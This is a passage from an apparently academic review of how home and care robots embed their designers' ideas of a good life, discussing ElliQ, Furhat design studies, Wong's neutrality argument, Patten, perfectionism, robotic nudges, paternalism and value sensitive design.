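Robertson finds the same conservatism in the United States. She looks at advertisements for Jibo, which a team based at MIT introduced in 2014 as "the first family robot", and Mother, a small monitoring device shaped like a Russian doll. Both campaigns showed white families with a mother, a father and children in upper-middle-class homes. Robertson interprets only these two campaigns and does not count how often such families appear in robot advertising generally. She attributes the conservatism to roboticists' dependence on money from states and corporations, and says their robots reflect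 what those funders already consider normal.

The year in which the Inobes' story is set has passed, and their robot housekeeper still does not exist. *Even in Japan, robots are a long way from being fully-fledged carers* (2026) describes engineers in a Tokyo laboratory who had tried hundreds of times over several weeks to get a humanoid robot to lift a mannequin from a bed, with mixed results. Robots this limited have not led people to move in with their in-laws, so the Inobes are evidence of the ideas that guide research, not of how robots affect families. *Staging the Robot*, which draws on 14 months of fieldwork in Japanese and British robotics laboratories in 2022 and 2023, suggests that such ideas still leave people out. The Japanese state, industry, media and universities promote care robots in terms that often overlook the people expected to use them.

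### How designers picture old age

Rießenberger and Fischer (2023), in *Age and gender in gerontechnology development*, review research on how designers of technology for older people form their ideas of those users. "Age scripting" happens when developers adopt common ideas about old people and build them into a product without reflecting on them. A developer who thinks of old people as frail and confused, for example, might give a robot three large buttons and no way to reprogram it.

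Rießenberger and Fischer link age scripts to design paternalism, which is paternalism by a product's designers. Designers may assume, for example, that older people do not want technology to bother them, and so deny them the chance to experiment with a device and adapt it to their own purposes. Age scripts and design paternalism reinforce each other. A designer who thinks older people cannot cope makes a product that leaves them little to do, and their limited use of it then seems to confirm the designer's opinion. Some older people also come to believe the stereotype about themselves.

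ElliQ, a small white tabletop robot with a tablet screen, has a more flattering script. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, designed it for people aged 60 and over who live alone or spend most of the day alone. ElliQ's website contrasts it with Amazon's Alexa, which mostly waits for a command. ElliQ looks for moments when its owner is free, then suggests an activity or starts a conversation. Dor Skuler, the company's chief executive, called it "a goal-oriented machine" in Fortune (2023). The table lists what ElliQ offers people or prompts them to do, with a possible reading of the ideal behind each.

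| What ElliQ prompts or offers | What a good old age would include |
|---|---|
| Asks about plans for the day, and afterwards how the outing went | Going out, and having something to tell |
| Encourages drinking water, eating well and taking medicine | Looking after one's own body |
| Offers exercise videos, and sets and tracks wellness goals | Keeping fit, and measuring it |
| Suggests cognitive games and trivia | Keeping the mind busy |
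| Offers mindfulness activities | Being calm |
| Sends messages, places video calls, and records and shares memories | Staying in touch with family and friends |

Fortune's report describes ElliQ's prompts about health, and Speech Technology's *Intuition Robotics Launches ElliQ Companion Robot* describes its exercise videos, goal tracking and memory recording. The robot's entry for a design award, iF Design's *ElliQ* (2025), adds "lifelong learning". In *Forget Gen Z*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes a user who is greeted by ElliQ every morning with a question about how he slept.

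Together, these prompts favour an old person who is active, sociable, health-conscious and above all independent. The company itself uses the phrase "independent aging", and on an older page of ElliQ's website it promises to keep users "healthy, thriving, and engaged". Many people in their seventies share this attractive ideal, but others hope to be free of goals in old age. A widower may want to spend the morning in silence with his late wife's letters, and a devout woman may want to spend it in prayer. A robot that looks for free moments to fill may have trouble telling such contemplation from boredom. The ideal of independence is not universal either. In many families, depending on one's children is an honourable stage of life, and managing alone would be a sign that the children had failed.

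Rießenberger and Fischer describe a habit among developers of treating ageing as a set of problems for technology to solve. ElliQ's makers could fairly answer that loneliness is a problem on almost any view of the good life, and that the robot seems to help. New York's state agency for the ageing gave ElliQ to socially isolated older people, and its acting director told Fortune that 95% of users reported feeling less lonely. Users averaged 33.6 interactions with the robot a day. These figures come from the agency running the programme, and without a similar group who had no robot, it is hard to know how much ElliQ contributed to the change. The figures make it unlikely that most users found the prompts a burden, but we can't tell from them whether people who feel less lonely have also come to see old age as the company does.

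### What designers notice about themselves

If designers regularly discussed the ideals in their products, they could at least argue about them. Cheon and Su, in *Integrating Roboticist Values into a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Humanoid Robots*, looked for such discussion in 27 interviews with pioneers of humanoid robotics. (Value sensitive design is a method of identifying the values of everyone a product affects and taking account of them throughout development.) The interviews came from an oral history in which more than 90 roboticists answered questions about their youth, reasons for entering the field and hopes for future robots. Cheon and Su coded the interviews separately, then agreed on themes.

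The 27 roboticists said very little about values or ethics. They spoke most about safety, by which they generally meant that a robot should not physically hurt its user, and less about reliability, transparency and human dignity. Seventeen had come to robotics by chance or drifted in from another field, usually to work on one part of a machine, such as its vision or its fingers. Many valued humanoids as a way of studying how people move, speak and think. None of this would give a roboticist much reason to ask what kind of household the finished robot would suit.

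Cheon and Su acknowledge that people describing their careers may leave out their philosophies. The pioneers' silence doesn't show that they had no values, and a younger engineer at a household-robot company might talk quite differently. The interviews do suggest that discussing values was not a routine part of the work. Cheon and Su also cite the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson, who studied roboticists at an MIT laboratory and found that they were often unaware of how much their machines reflected their personal difficulties.

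Markelius (2024), in *An Empirical Design Justice Approach to Identifying Ethical Considerations*, gives some reason to doubt that handing the design to other people is enough to escape the roboticists' tastes. Design justice pays attention to who takes part in design and how inequalities of race, gender, class and disability affect it. Markelius recruited nine people aged 18 to 40 in Gothenburg, Sweden, and deliberately included indigenous, queer and disabled participants. Each attended three sessions over two weeks and designed a character for Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, which used a language model to converse. They also designed its place in their lives and the terms on which they would use it.

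When the participants discussed how their own identity had influenced the design, two said they had made a robot that looked like them, and two others said they had followed their own ideological or aesthetic values. Three people chose a female face because they found it beautiful or pleasant to look at. Three were reluctant to choose traits such as the robot's race and gender at all, for fear of reinforcing stereotypes. One of these three doubted that leaving such traits out would help, because users would imagine them anyway.

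The central finding rests on four people, and Markelius presents the results as particular to this group. The study also had no comparison group of professional designers. The participants were imagining robots for their own lives, where a robot with its owner's freckles imposes nothing on anyone else. If one of them joined a robotics company and made the same choices for a hundred thousand households, customers would have to live with that person's taste. Hiring a different designer would only replace it with another person's taste. Even in the study, the participants had to choose from 27 faces that Furhat's makers had designed, and they remarked on how little ethnic variety there was.

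### Adapting, refusing and finding other uses

In the same sessions, some participants found that the robot's behavior didn't fit them. An autistic participant felt uncomfortable because Furhat constantly held eye contact. Five participants complained about how it took turns in conversation, and one said that being talked over brought back feelings she knew well as a woman. The robot's expressions suited its words in English and Swedish but seemed random in Swahili.

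When a robot suits people badly, they can respond by changing their own behaviour. A roboticist interviewed by Cheon and Su had watched children look for a level at which they could play with a robot and quickly learn to avoid the parts of the game it could not do. Institutions adapt too. Gray (2026) describes Robot Friendly, a Japanese programme that helps businesses and public places accommodate the robots that people regard as family members, and sees new norms forming as a result. One of Markelius's participants said that young speakers of Sámi, an indigenous language of Scandinavia, sound old-fashioned because they learn from static material online. This is one person's observation and is not about robots, but it is the kind of change to look for if children start learning to talk partly from machines.

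In *Engineering Cheerful Robots* (2018), Raya Jones of Cardiff University asks whether robots can pass a culture's values on to children. The title comes from the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who used "cheerful robot" for a person who is content with their place in society because they cannot question the order that assigned it. Jones concludes that robots can pass on values, but only if children meet them regularly, and that the lesson may differ from the one the designers planned. Some parents worried that Amazon's Echo speaker was teaching their children to be rude, since it answers brusque commands and doesn't require a "please". Jones calls the evidence for this anecdotal at best.

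A more encouraging case comes from a crèche at the University of California San Diego, where researchers introduced Sony's two-legged robot QRIO. Some toddlers cried when it fell over. The researchers advised the teachers to tell the children not to worry, because a fall could not damage the robot. The teachers ignored this advice and taught the children to be careful with QRIO, so that they would not learn that pushing one another over was acceptable. Later the children seldom cried when the robot fell, and helped it up instead.

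Jones also shows how easily designers can generalize from one user to all users. Suppose a robot raises an autistic child's social skills to the average for the child's age. The same robot might not raise another child's average skills above average. If it helps the autistic child because it is simpler than a person, a child who already copes with people might learn less from it than from human company, and regular use could hold that child back. A designer who looked only at the improvement in test scores would miss this.

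Other users resist more directly. The roboticist who watched the children adapt also noticed that adults tried to make the robot break, to prove themselves better than it. The designers of the solar lighting kit must have expected people to tamper with it, since they gave it special plugs. Markelius's participants all worked with the same hardware but had different ideas of what a robot was for. One wanted a professional assistant, another a political "partner in crime", another a pet or child to protect, and a fourth a pretend relative. But they were invited to invent, and buyers of a finished product aren't always.

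These scattered cases show that a script does not automatically take effect, but not how often people reshape a robot or give way to it. The teachers at the crèche had authority over how the children treated QRIO, while the lighting kit's contractor forbade users to let anyone else repair it. People's freedom to reshape a device seems to depend heavily on such arrangements.

### Telling style from imposition

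Every robot has some style, but not every stylistic choice imposes a way of life. A workable test is to ask whether people can avoid the design, change it, and live otherwise without penalty. Sottsass's bookcase imposes little, since anyone who dislikes it can buy a different one. A tenant in a modernist housing block has fewer choices, though the architect's taste may be no stronger than Sottsass's.

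A robot can have many settings and still not let people change what matters to them. Markelius's participants could adjust 13 traits in Furhat's design software, including the robot's face, its warmth and how often it took the initiative. They could not adjust how long it held a person's gaze, which was what troubled the autistic participant, and they could not interrupt it while it was speaking. For these participants, the choice of face was a matter of style, but the robot's long gaze and uninterruptible speech were closer to an imposed norm of conversation.

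ElliQ passes the test fairly well when its owner has chosen it. The owner can switch it off with a button on its base, though the maker considers this unnecessary because the robot goes quiet at night. Owners can return it within 30 days for a refund of the $249.99 enrolment fee, less a $49.99 charge, and can cancel the subscription later. Anyone who cancels must pay $1,500 if they don't return the robot within 45 days. These charges are ordinary for a rented appliance. ElliQ shares information about its owner's health with relatives only if the owner consents.

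An older person may not be free to ignore a robot's prompts to drink water or go for a walk if somebody else supplies the robot. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* reports that agencies in several American states have given ElliQ to older people free of charge. A free robot is easy to refuse if the person loses nothing else by refusing it. But if an agency had cut its home visits because clients now had ElliQ, a man who sent the robot back would lose company he used to have. A daughter who pays for the subscription may also be upset if her father unplugs the robot.

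A design can fail the test and still be acceptable. A robot that always stops for a child in its path imposes a norm on an owner in a hurry, but the owner has no good reason to object. Designers who impose a norm need a justification that the people affected could reasonably be expected to accept, and protecting a child is a far better justification than a preference for bare floors. A robot can also pass the test while still influencing people, which is probably unavoidable. Some philosophers of technology therefore understand freedom as a way of living with such influences rather than as their absence.

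A harder problem is that the test relies on people noticing a penalty, and those who have adapted most completely may notice none. Mills's cheerful robots would pass every part of it. The woman who rolled up her rug may, a year later, sincerely prefer a bare hallway. That alone is not suspicious, since people's tastes often change. We would learn more from what happened if she wanted the rug back. If the robot can learn to go round it, she has changed her mind and can change it again. If the only robots on sale need bare floors, and her home help now comes once a month because the robot does the cleaning, her contentment is weak evidence that she had a choice.

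## Whether any robot can be neutral about the good life

Wong (2011), in *Technology, Recommendation and Design*, argues that a company can't build a robot that is neutral about how people should live, even if it doesn't want to push its tastes on customers. People disagree about how to live, and a few specialists design what everyone else uses, so some people will always end up with products that reflect values they don't share.

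### Wong's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In matters that are theirs to decide, people should be free to live by their own view of the good life, as long as they harm nobody else. No one should impose another view on them.
2. Modern societies contain many views of the good life, which may conflict and are equally valid.
3. Technology carries values, and these influence, constrain or shape the people who use it.
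4. A small number of specialists design and produce technology, and the public mostly cannot take part.
5. The values in a technology are therefore bound to clash with those of some users.
6. So the freedom described in the first step is unattainable.

Imagine a cooking robot whose designers share flats and eat at odd hours. They build it to cook each person's dinner when they come home, which suits many households. But one family sees dinner as a time to sit down together, and with this robot somebody's food always goes cold while they wait for the others. After a few months they mostly eat separately, though nobody at the company had anything against family dinners.

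Wong thinks the claim that technology carries values is enough to prove the conclusion, since users can't escape the values in the things they use. That seems too quick. If the robot had happened to hold every meal until eight, it would be odd to say that its designers had imposed anything on this family. The argument also needs values to clash, but that requires only that people disagree. A monist, who thinks one view of the good life is correct, can therefore accept most of the argument. The monist might just be less troubled by the result because, as Wong points out, if a view were the only valid one, that would be at least one reason to impose it.

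### Influence and imposition

Wong moves quickly from saying that technology influences people to saying that it imposes values on them. But the paper also sets out a stricter standard, from the philosopher Kalle Grill. Grill's four conditions for paternalism are interference, lack of consent, concern for the person's own good and an assumption of knowing better. Interference means closing off a choice or replacing the person's judgement with one's own, whether by force, manipulation or incentives.

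By that standard, the cooking robot influences the family without clearly interfering, since family members can still wait for one another and reheat the food. A robot that refused to serve anyone after nine would interfere. If every influence counted as imposition, no one would ever have been free of it, because neighbours, advertisements and the price of bread also affect how people live.

The argument does support the weaker conclusion that people who use technology cannot avoid the influence of other people's values, and that some of them will find it unwelcome. How much this matters depends on how strong the influence is, how easily people can escape it, and what part of life it affects. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Hindering someone's religion is serious, while making them stop at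 a red light hardly violates their autonomy. Likewise, a robot vacuum that noisily interrupts someone's prayers interferes more seriously than one that interrupts the weather forecast.

Wong hopes that people will worry less about paternalism once they see that it is inevitable. But even if some paternalism is unavoidable, a large amount can still be objectionable. Wong says the argument is not a defence of paternalism. It may not even concern paternalism in the strict sense, since designers may be thinking of their profits rather than the user's good.

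### Buying, refusing and helping to design

Wong's argument assumes that people don't give up technology and can't easily switch to a product that suits them better. The first assumption isn't yet true of humanoid robots for the home, which nearly everyone manages without. A company might therefore reply that nobody has to buy its robot, so anyone who does has agreed to the values in it. The assumption is more plausible where a public service depends on the technology. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (Hofmann, 2026) gives the example of a town that offers public benefits only through an AI scheduling system, so residents have to accept its conditions even if they find them objectionable.

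Switching is also difficult because the values in technology are often hidden from ordinary users, as the philosopher Philip Brey argues in work Wong cites. The box doesn't show how the robot ranks privacy, so a family that buys it has not given informed consent to that ranking. Wong thinks philosophers should at least tell the public about such values, which would make a purchase better evidence of agreement.

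Participatory design, in which users help to develop a product, seems to contradict the claim that only a few people design technology, but Wong replies that companies don't usually work this way. If the maker of the cooking robot had invited forty families to help, one of them would probably have mentioned shared dinners, which would have improved the robot. But if the company then sold half a million robots, nearly all its customers would still have had no part in the design. The forty families might also have disagreed with each other. Participation can reduce clashes, but it can eliminate them only in special cases, such as when a household designs a robot for its own use.

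Wong wants philosophers to help choose the values in products, tell the public how to use those products, and criticise people who ignore the advice. To avoid elitism, Wong borrows the political theorist Michael Walzer's idea that social critics should argue from values that people in their society already hold. Philosophers would take part in public debate, work out what users care about, and base their recommendations on that, so the advice would be less alien to the people who receive it. But the family and the flatmates live in the same society, and its shared values may not be enough to determine when a robot should serve dinner.

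### People who never chose the robot

Wong's argument is about users, but in one respect it is stronger for the bystanders of a pervasive robot. Wong has to assume that users cannot easily opt out, whereas a patient on a ward where a robot makes its rounds plainly cannot opt out and never opted in.

In another respect the argument is weaker for bystanders, because the ideal of freedom covers only matters that are a person's own to decide. No single pedestrian can decide how everyone uses the pavement, so a delivery robot that takes up half of it may be unfair to pedestrians without imposing a view of the good life. A hospital robot that cheerfully greets every patient at seven comes closer to imposing one, at least on a patient who would rather be left alone while he is ill.

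If a robot wakes a patient only to suit the hospital's timetable, the hospital has to show that the timetable is fair to everyone on the ward, because it can't claim that waking him is for his own good.

### Neutral in aim, justification or effect

Whether neutrality is possible also depends on whether the aim, the justification or the effect of a design has to be neutral. Political philosophers have debated the same question about the state for decades, and Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* gives definitions that apply fairly well to designers. A policy is neutral in aim if nobody adopts it to make a particular view of the good life more or less successful. It is neutral in justification if the basic reason for it does not rest on a judgement about the worth of such a view. It is neutral in effect if it leaves the different views as successful as they would otherwise have been, or comes with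 other policies that make up the difference.

Patten thinks all three are unsatisfactory and proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate rival views equally. The table applies the four standards to the cooking robot.

| Kind of neutrality | What the designers would have to do | Could they do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Not try to make shared or separate dinners more common | Yes |
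| Justification | Choose the timing without judging one way of eating better | Yes, if they have another reason, such as fewer complaints |
| Effect | Leave both ways of eating as easy and as popular as before, or compensate for the change | Almost never |
| Treatment | Give both ways of eating comparable help | Often, if they know about the difference |

Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification are the easiest kinds to achieve, but they guarantee little. Patten imagines a state that establishes the majority's religion purely to strengthen its own authority, with no opinion on whether the religion is true. Most people would call this policy plainly biased, even though it is neutral in both aim and justification. The cooking robot's designers are in a similar position if they chose separate dinners only because trial households complained less.

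A robot that takes its priorities from a vision-language model can meet these two standards, neutral aims and neutral reasons, without anyone trying. If the robot ranks privacy low but nobody chose that ranking, nobody had an aim or a reason that could be biased. A resident who cares about privacy is still no better off than if someone had chosen the ranking deliberately.

Neutrality of effect, on the other hand, is too demanding. Patten notes that even basic liberties fail this standard, because boring and unpopular ways of life lose followers more easily once people are free to leave. Any useful robot will fail it too. By making separate dinners effortless, the cooking robot makes them more attractive relative to shared ones, even if the family can still eat together as easily as before. How we judge the robot's effect also depends on the baseline. Shared dinners may be harder than before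 the family had a robot, but easier than they would be with a rival machine that cooks only one portion.

To explain equal treatment, Patten describes a local authority that opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many people want to play softball, but only a handful want cricket, too few for a game. The softball players benefit far more, but the authority has given both groups the same right to use the field. The designers of the cooking robot could do something similar by letting households choose whether it serves each person on arrival or holds the food until everyone is home.

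Patten describes three ways for a state to treat different views equally. It can stay out of the matter and apply the same general rules to everyone. It can provide only things that are useful in almost any life, such as a fire service. Or it can support several ways of living, with comparable help for each. A robot's designers could have it do nothing at mealtimes until someone gives instructions, limit it to jobs like detecting smoke, or build in several ways of serving dinner. The last option requires designers to know how people eat, and there will always be customs they have never heard of. Comparable help can also be hard to define when one custom needs only a small software change and another needs a new robot arm.

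Patten bases this kind of neutrality on the value of giving people a fair opportunity to live by their own view of the good life. He does not claim that this value is itself neutral, and some people reject it. A state therefore has no reason to be neutral towards views that deny others the same opportunity, and it may also depart from neutrality when something else matters more. On this reasoning, designers would not owe a man who wants to keep his wife indoors the same help they give a woman who wants to go out.

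Patten also holds that governments have a reason to be neutral that doesn't apply to individuals in the same way. A robotics company with many competitors is probably closer to an individual, so it may reasonably make a robot for people who love family dinners. A public agency that hands out robots has more of a government's responsibilities, and perhaps so does a company that makes the only robot people can get.

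### The case for promoting good lives

Perfectionists reject the demand for neutrality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, they hold that no general principle of political morality forbids a state to promote good ways of living, even when people disagree about which ones are good. Joseph Raz made an influential case for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that strict neutrality would endanger many cherished parts of a culture, because valuable ways of life need political support to survive. Wall's *The legacy of Joseph Raz* presents this as a liberal position, since Raz valued personal autonomy highly.

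Raz was also a pluralist. He thought there were many good ways of life, some of them incompatible, but that other ways of life were worthless or demeaning. Wall has suggested a limited neutrality that fits this view. Under it, a state would stay neutral between ideals that cannot be ranked by reason, but it may favour good ideals over bad ones. A robot designed on this principle would equally support someone who wanted to become a nun and someone who wanted to become a mother, but it could discourage a man from spending his evenings gambling.

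A common objection to perfectionism is that favouring one ideal disrespects reasonable people who hold another. Perfectionists can reply that respecting people means respecting their ability to think, and that people can change their minds when someone offers good reasons. This defence works only if the reasons are stated openly. The robot would have to tell the gambler something they can argue with, such as "You asked me to help you save money, and you lost £200 last night", rather than quietly hide the tablet.

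The objection still has some force, because people's deepest commitments are often part of who they are. *Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice* (Klincewicz, 2019) draws on developmental psychology and Stoic ethics to propose a framework for designing robots that encourage moral improvement. The ancient Stoics thought wise people would free themselves from grief. A widow who regards her grief as a last duty to her husband might find a Stoic robot offensive, and her objection would be based on an ideal of love rather than a passing mood.

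Raz's argument is also about states, whose governments citizens can vote out of office or challenge in court. A company's customers have much less power over it, and the company profits if they come to want what it sells. Someone who thinks the state should promote friendship and the arts might still not want a robotics company to do it.

### Robots that nudge

Many designers would be content to arrange options so that people tend to choose well. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this a nudge. A canteen nudges customers towards fruit by putting it in front of the chips, and an employer nudges staff to save by enrolling them in a pension scheme unless they object.

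Thaler and Sunstein argue that people make many choices automatically, following whatever layout or default they meet, and that somebody has to choose that layout or default. They call their position "libertarian paternalism" because it steers people towards what is supposed to be good for them without blocking other choices or making them much harder.

Unlike a canteen counter, a robot can follow someone into the kitchen. In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin argue that a robot's physical presence may give it more influence over people than an app has. It can cross its arms, tilt its head or touch someone on the shoulder, and designers can control these signals more precisely than one person can control another. They also see an advantage for the owner, who could choose which nudges to allow from a robot but not from a friend.

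Borenstein and Arkin describe three levels of control over a robot's nudges. With "opt in", the robot nudges only in ways that its owner has chosen. With "opt out", it nudges by default until the owner changes the setting. With "no way out", people can avoid the nudges only by not buying or using the robot. Since people tend to keep the default, an opt-out robot would influence many owners who had never thought about whether they wanted to be nudged.

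Borenstein and Arkin think there is a plausible case for nudging people for their own good, but they leave aside when it is permissible and turn to nudges that benefit others. For example, a robot might tap a parent who is working to draw attention to a child who has been alone in front of the television for hours. The parent might be startled or feel accused of neglect. In a follow-up, Borenstein and Arkin (2016) ask whether robots should encourage empathy for the good of society, which they consider even more controversial than nudging people for their own good.

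A nudge leaves people free only if they can notice it and resist it. Calboli (2022) describes how scholars have called for nudges to be transparent to protect people's ability to make their own decisions. Anyone can see where the fruit is on a canteen counter, but it is harder to recognise a robot's tilted head as a product feature, particularly if the robot has learned which gestures work on its owner. Hofmann discusses the legal scholar Karen Yeung's term "hypernudge" for this kind of personalised steering by computer. If a robot learns that a man gives in when it sounds disappointed, it could use that tone on him every day, and he might never connect it with his new habits.

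Hofmann raises two further problems. In traditional paternalism, someone such as a doctor or a parent decides what is good for another person and can be asked to explain. An AI system may steer people without anyone having made that decision. It can also be hard to tell whose interests the system serves. If a robot recommends a daily exercise class that its manufacturer sells, the recommendation benefits both the owner's health and the company's income, and the owner can't easily find out which the designers had in mind.

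### Urging a reluctant man to exercise

Medical ethicists who accept some paternalism usually attach conditions to it. Four common ones are that the person faces a serious harm, that stepping in is likely to prevent it, that the benefit outweighs what the person loses, and that no less intrusive step would work. Unlike Grill's conditions, which define paternalism, these are used to judge whether it is justified.

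Suppose a 79-year-old retired bus driver has fallen twice this year. His physiotherapist has prescribed ten minutes of leg exercises a day, but he finds them tedious and would rather listen to the radio. His home robot could remind him, plead with him, switch off the radio, or tell his daughter.

Another fall could break his hip, which would be a serious harm. If he were steady on his feet and just disliked exercise, the case would be much weaker, because the robot would be promoting an ideal of active old age more than protecting him from a specific harm.

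**Likelihood.** Strength and balance exercises can reduce falls, but only if he does them. Borenstein and Arkin warn that people may start to avoid a robot that gives them negative feedback. If he shuts the robot in a cupboard, it can't call for help when he falls.

If a robot gives a man orders at home to lower his risk of a broken hip, someone has to weigh that lower risk against his irritation at being told what to do. His physiotherapist can estimate the risk, but he knows far more about the irritation. He might also value an undisturbed afternoon more than a slightly better chance of walking well at 85. A designer who sets the robot to override that preference is relying on a view of the good life, even if the only stated purpose is safety.

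To interfere as little as possible, the robot could begin by asking him why he skips the exercises. If he is bored, it could suggest doing them during his favourite programme. Switching off the radio or telling his daughter would be hard to justify while such options remain, and telling his daughter would also invade his privacy. A single daily reminder that he can turn off probably meets all four conditions.

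How far the robot may go also depends on what he understands. Borenstein and Arkin distinguish weak paternalism from strong paternalism. Weak paternalism prevents people from harming themselves when they would presumably have chosen differently with more knowledge or full mental competence. Strong paternalism overrides a voluntary choice. If he wrongly thinks the exercises caused his falls, correcting him may be enough. If he knows the risk of skipping them and still refuses, further pressure needs a much stronger justification.

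Dementia would strengthen the case for intervening, but it would not remove his right to a say. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that people with a reduced capacity for self-determination still have a right to take part in governing their own lives. He might be unable to judge the risk of a fall but still able to choose which exercise to do, or whether to do it before or after lunch.

He might also have asked for the pressure himself. If he told the robot in January to nag him every day, he has consented to the nagging and it is not paternalistic. If he then tells it to stop in March, the robot could treat the January request as his considered judgement and the March one as laziness, but he may have learned what it is like to live with a nagging robot. It should normally obey the later instruction, because otherwise he could not turn off a setting that he chose to turn on.

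### Freedom as a practice

Some philosophers of technology understand freedom as a way of living with influences, drawing on the late work of Michel Foucault. He came to see freedom as a practice in which people reflect on the forces that shape their lives and try to change them. Opting out of one nudge doesn't free anyone from influence, since the fruit and the chips have to go somewhere on the counter, and any arrangement affects what people choose. On this view, freedom depends on whether people can develop a critical and creative relationship with the technology they use.

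The retired bus driver might practise this kind of freedom by moving the reminder to the end of his radio programme and giving the robot a ridiculous voice, so that its expressions of disappointment no longer sway him. He might also invite a neighbour to do the exercises with him, which would give him company as well as stronger legs. Designers could help by making the robot's prompts easy to see and change. On this account, the utopian designers were wrong to prescribe a single way of living, and later designers who hoped to support every lifestyle without influencing any were naive.

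This seems a realistic account of how a healthy, confident person lives with a robot, but living this way is much harder for people who depend on one. A woman who needs a robot to lift her out of bed cannot easily experiment with it. She may be tired or in pain, and she may worry that the staff will think her difficult if she complains. Designers could also use the account as an excuse, by telling anyone who felt dominated by a robot to engage with it more creatively.

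Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative and positive liberty helps explain the danger. Negative liberty is the absence of interference by others, and positive liberty is being one's own master. Freedom as a practice is closer to positive liberty, which Berlin thought was open to abuse by people who claim to know what someone's true self wants. The woman in bed also needs some negative liberty, including a way to stop the robot that works every time and has no penalty for her.

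A person who depends on others can still have the kind of freedom Foucault had in mind, but other people have to support it. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that autonomy depends partly on recognition from others, and that people need material, legal and cultural resources to exercise it. The woman in bed might need a carer who has time to ask how she wants the robot to lift her, knows how to change its settings, and will lift her by hand on days when she doesn't want the robot. A care home that bought the robot to save on staff may not have such a carer.

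## Values fixed in advance by experts, companies and governments

A woman who needs a robot to lift her out of bed cannot easily correct its priorities while it is lifting her. One way to protect her is to decide the robot's values before she starts using it. Philosophers, engineers, companies and governments have all tried to do this, through methods ranging from interviewing future users to passing laws. Whoever sets the values then has to justify them to people who had no part in the decision.

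### Value sensitive design on a care robot

Value sensitive design is the best-known method. *About VSD*, a short account on the method's website, dates it to the 1990s and describes conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Design teams repeat all three, and the results of each can change the others.

*Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* applies the method to PHAROS 2.0, a robot that helps older people exercise at home. It shows and explains exercises, uses a camera to recognise which one the person is doing, recommends others and reports to medical staff.

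In the conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the robot affects and what is at stake for them. Direct stakeholders use the robot or its output, like the bus driver and the physiotherapist who reads the reports. Indirect stakeholders feel its effects without using it, like a neighbour who walks in front of the camera. In this method, a value is "what a person or group of people consider important in life". The team also looks for conflicts between values. For example, PHAROS helps its users but reduces their privacy, because it keeps records of their health and exercise.

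In the empirical investigation, the team uses interviews, surveys or observation to check these ideas against what the people concerned think. The bus driver might not mind the exercises but hate being filmed in his vest. In the technical investigation, the team examines which features of the robot support a value and which hinder it. It might find that the physiotherapist needs only a count of completed exercises, so the video never has to leave the flat. The team then builds a prototype, tests it with stakeholders and repeats the process using what it has learned.

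To get from a value to a feature, designers can use a "values hierarchy", which the philosopher Ibo van de Poel devised. They translate each value into norms, which tell people what to do or avoid, and each norm into design requirements. Read upwards, the hierarchy gives the reason for every requirement. The PHAROS study does this for respect for human autonomy:

| Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|
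| Fit the robot's intervention to the person receiving it | Recognise automatically whether someone is a patient or a member of staff |
| Protect privacy and obtain consent to the use of data | Ask for consent in short, clear spoken prompts |
| Leave people free to make their own sense of things | Let people override the robot and gradually change how it interacts with them |

A hierarchy like this makes a design easier to challenge, because anyone can ask what a feature is for. It can also expose conflicts between values. A robot that distinguishes patients from staff to support autonomy has to identify everyone who comes into the room, including a neighbour. The hierarchy doesn't determine whether the benefit to autonomy justifies identifying them all.

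The PHAROS study ranks some values by conceptual reasoning. It suggests that at home, privacy and safety may matter more than human contact and trust, because patients and their carers already trust one another there. But a widower whose only regular visitor was the physiotherapist might well put human contact first, and the study reports no interviews with people like him.

### What people value and what should win

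Suppose the team does carry out the interviews, and finds that the bus driver cares most about undisturbed afternoons, his daughter about preventing another fall, and the health service about the physiotherapist's time. The team still has to choose one default, even though these sincere answers differ.

The philosopher Naomi Jacobs, drawing on her earlier work with Alina Huldtgren and on that of Noëmi Manders-Huits, argues that value sensitive design gives the team no justification for choosing among values. It also tends to treat whatever stakeholders value as what the design ought to serve. If the daughter wants to listen in through the robot's microphone whenever she likes, an interview can establish that she wants this but not that she should have it. And if the team presents the finished robot as reflecting "stakeholders' values", it hides its own choices and gives them an authority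 that nobody has justified.

Defenders reply that the method is open on purpose. Bednar and Spiekermann note in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* that the method's leading proponents, Batya Friedman and David Hendry, allow any ethical theory and let the people involved in a design decide what makes a value moral. Friedman and Hendry also encourage designers to state their own values openly and ground the method in human well-being, justice and dignity, which they regard as universal.

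There is a good case for this openness, because a Catholic hospital and a secular one can both use the method without first adopting the other's ethics. But the bus driver could appeal to well-being and dignity in asking to be left alone, and his daughter could appeal to the same values in trying to keep him on his feet. The robot needs a ranking of values, which the method does not provide. Jacobs adds that designers still get little help with making their own values explicit.

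### A list of opportunities

Jacobs's own remedy is to add the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities to value sensitive design. Nussbaum holds that all people are morally equal and entitled to a life worth living, and that such a life requires these capabilities. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, such as being able to travel. Philosophers in this tradition call actually travelling a functioning.

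Nussbaum's ten capabilities are, roughly, being able to live a life of normal length; have good health; keep one's body safe from violation; use one's senses, imagination and thought; have emotions and attachments; form one's own conception of the good; have respectful relationships; show concern for other species; play; and have some control over one's political and material surroundings. She argues that everyone should reach a threshold level of each.

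The approach focuses on whether people can turn a device into an opportunity. Jacobs describes a woman who buys a fitness tracker, is healthy enough to run and has a park nearby. But women can't safely go out alone in her neighbourhood, so the tracker does little for her. Similarly, an exercise robot that recognises only standing exercises would be useless to a man in a wheelchair. If the makers intended the robot for people like him, and it leaves him below the threshold for health while helping others above it, Jacobs would say the design may be unjust as well as inadequate. The team would have a reason to change it even if nobody in the interviews had mentioned wheelchairs.

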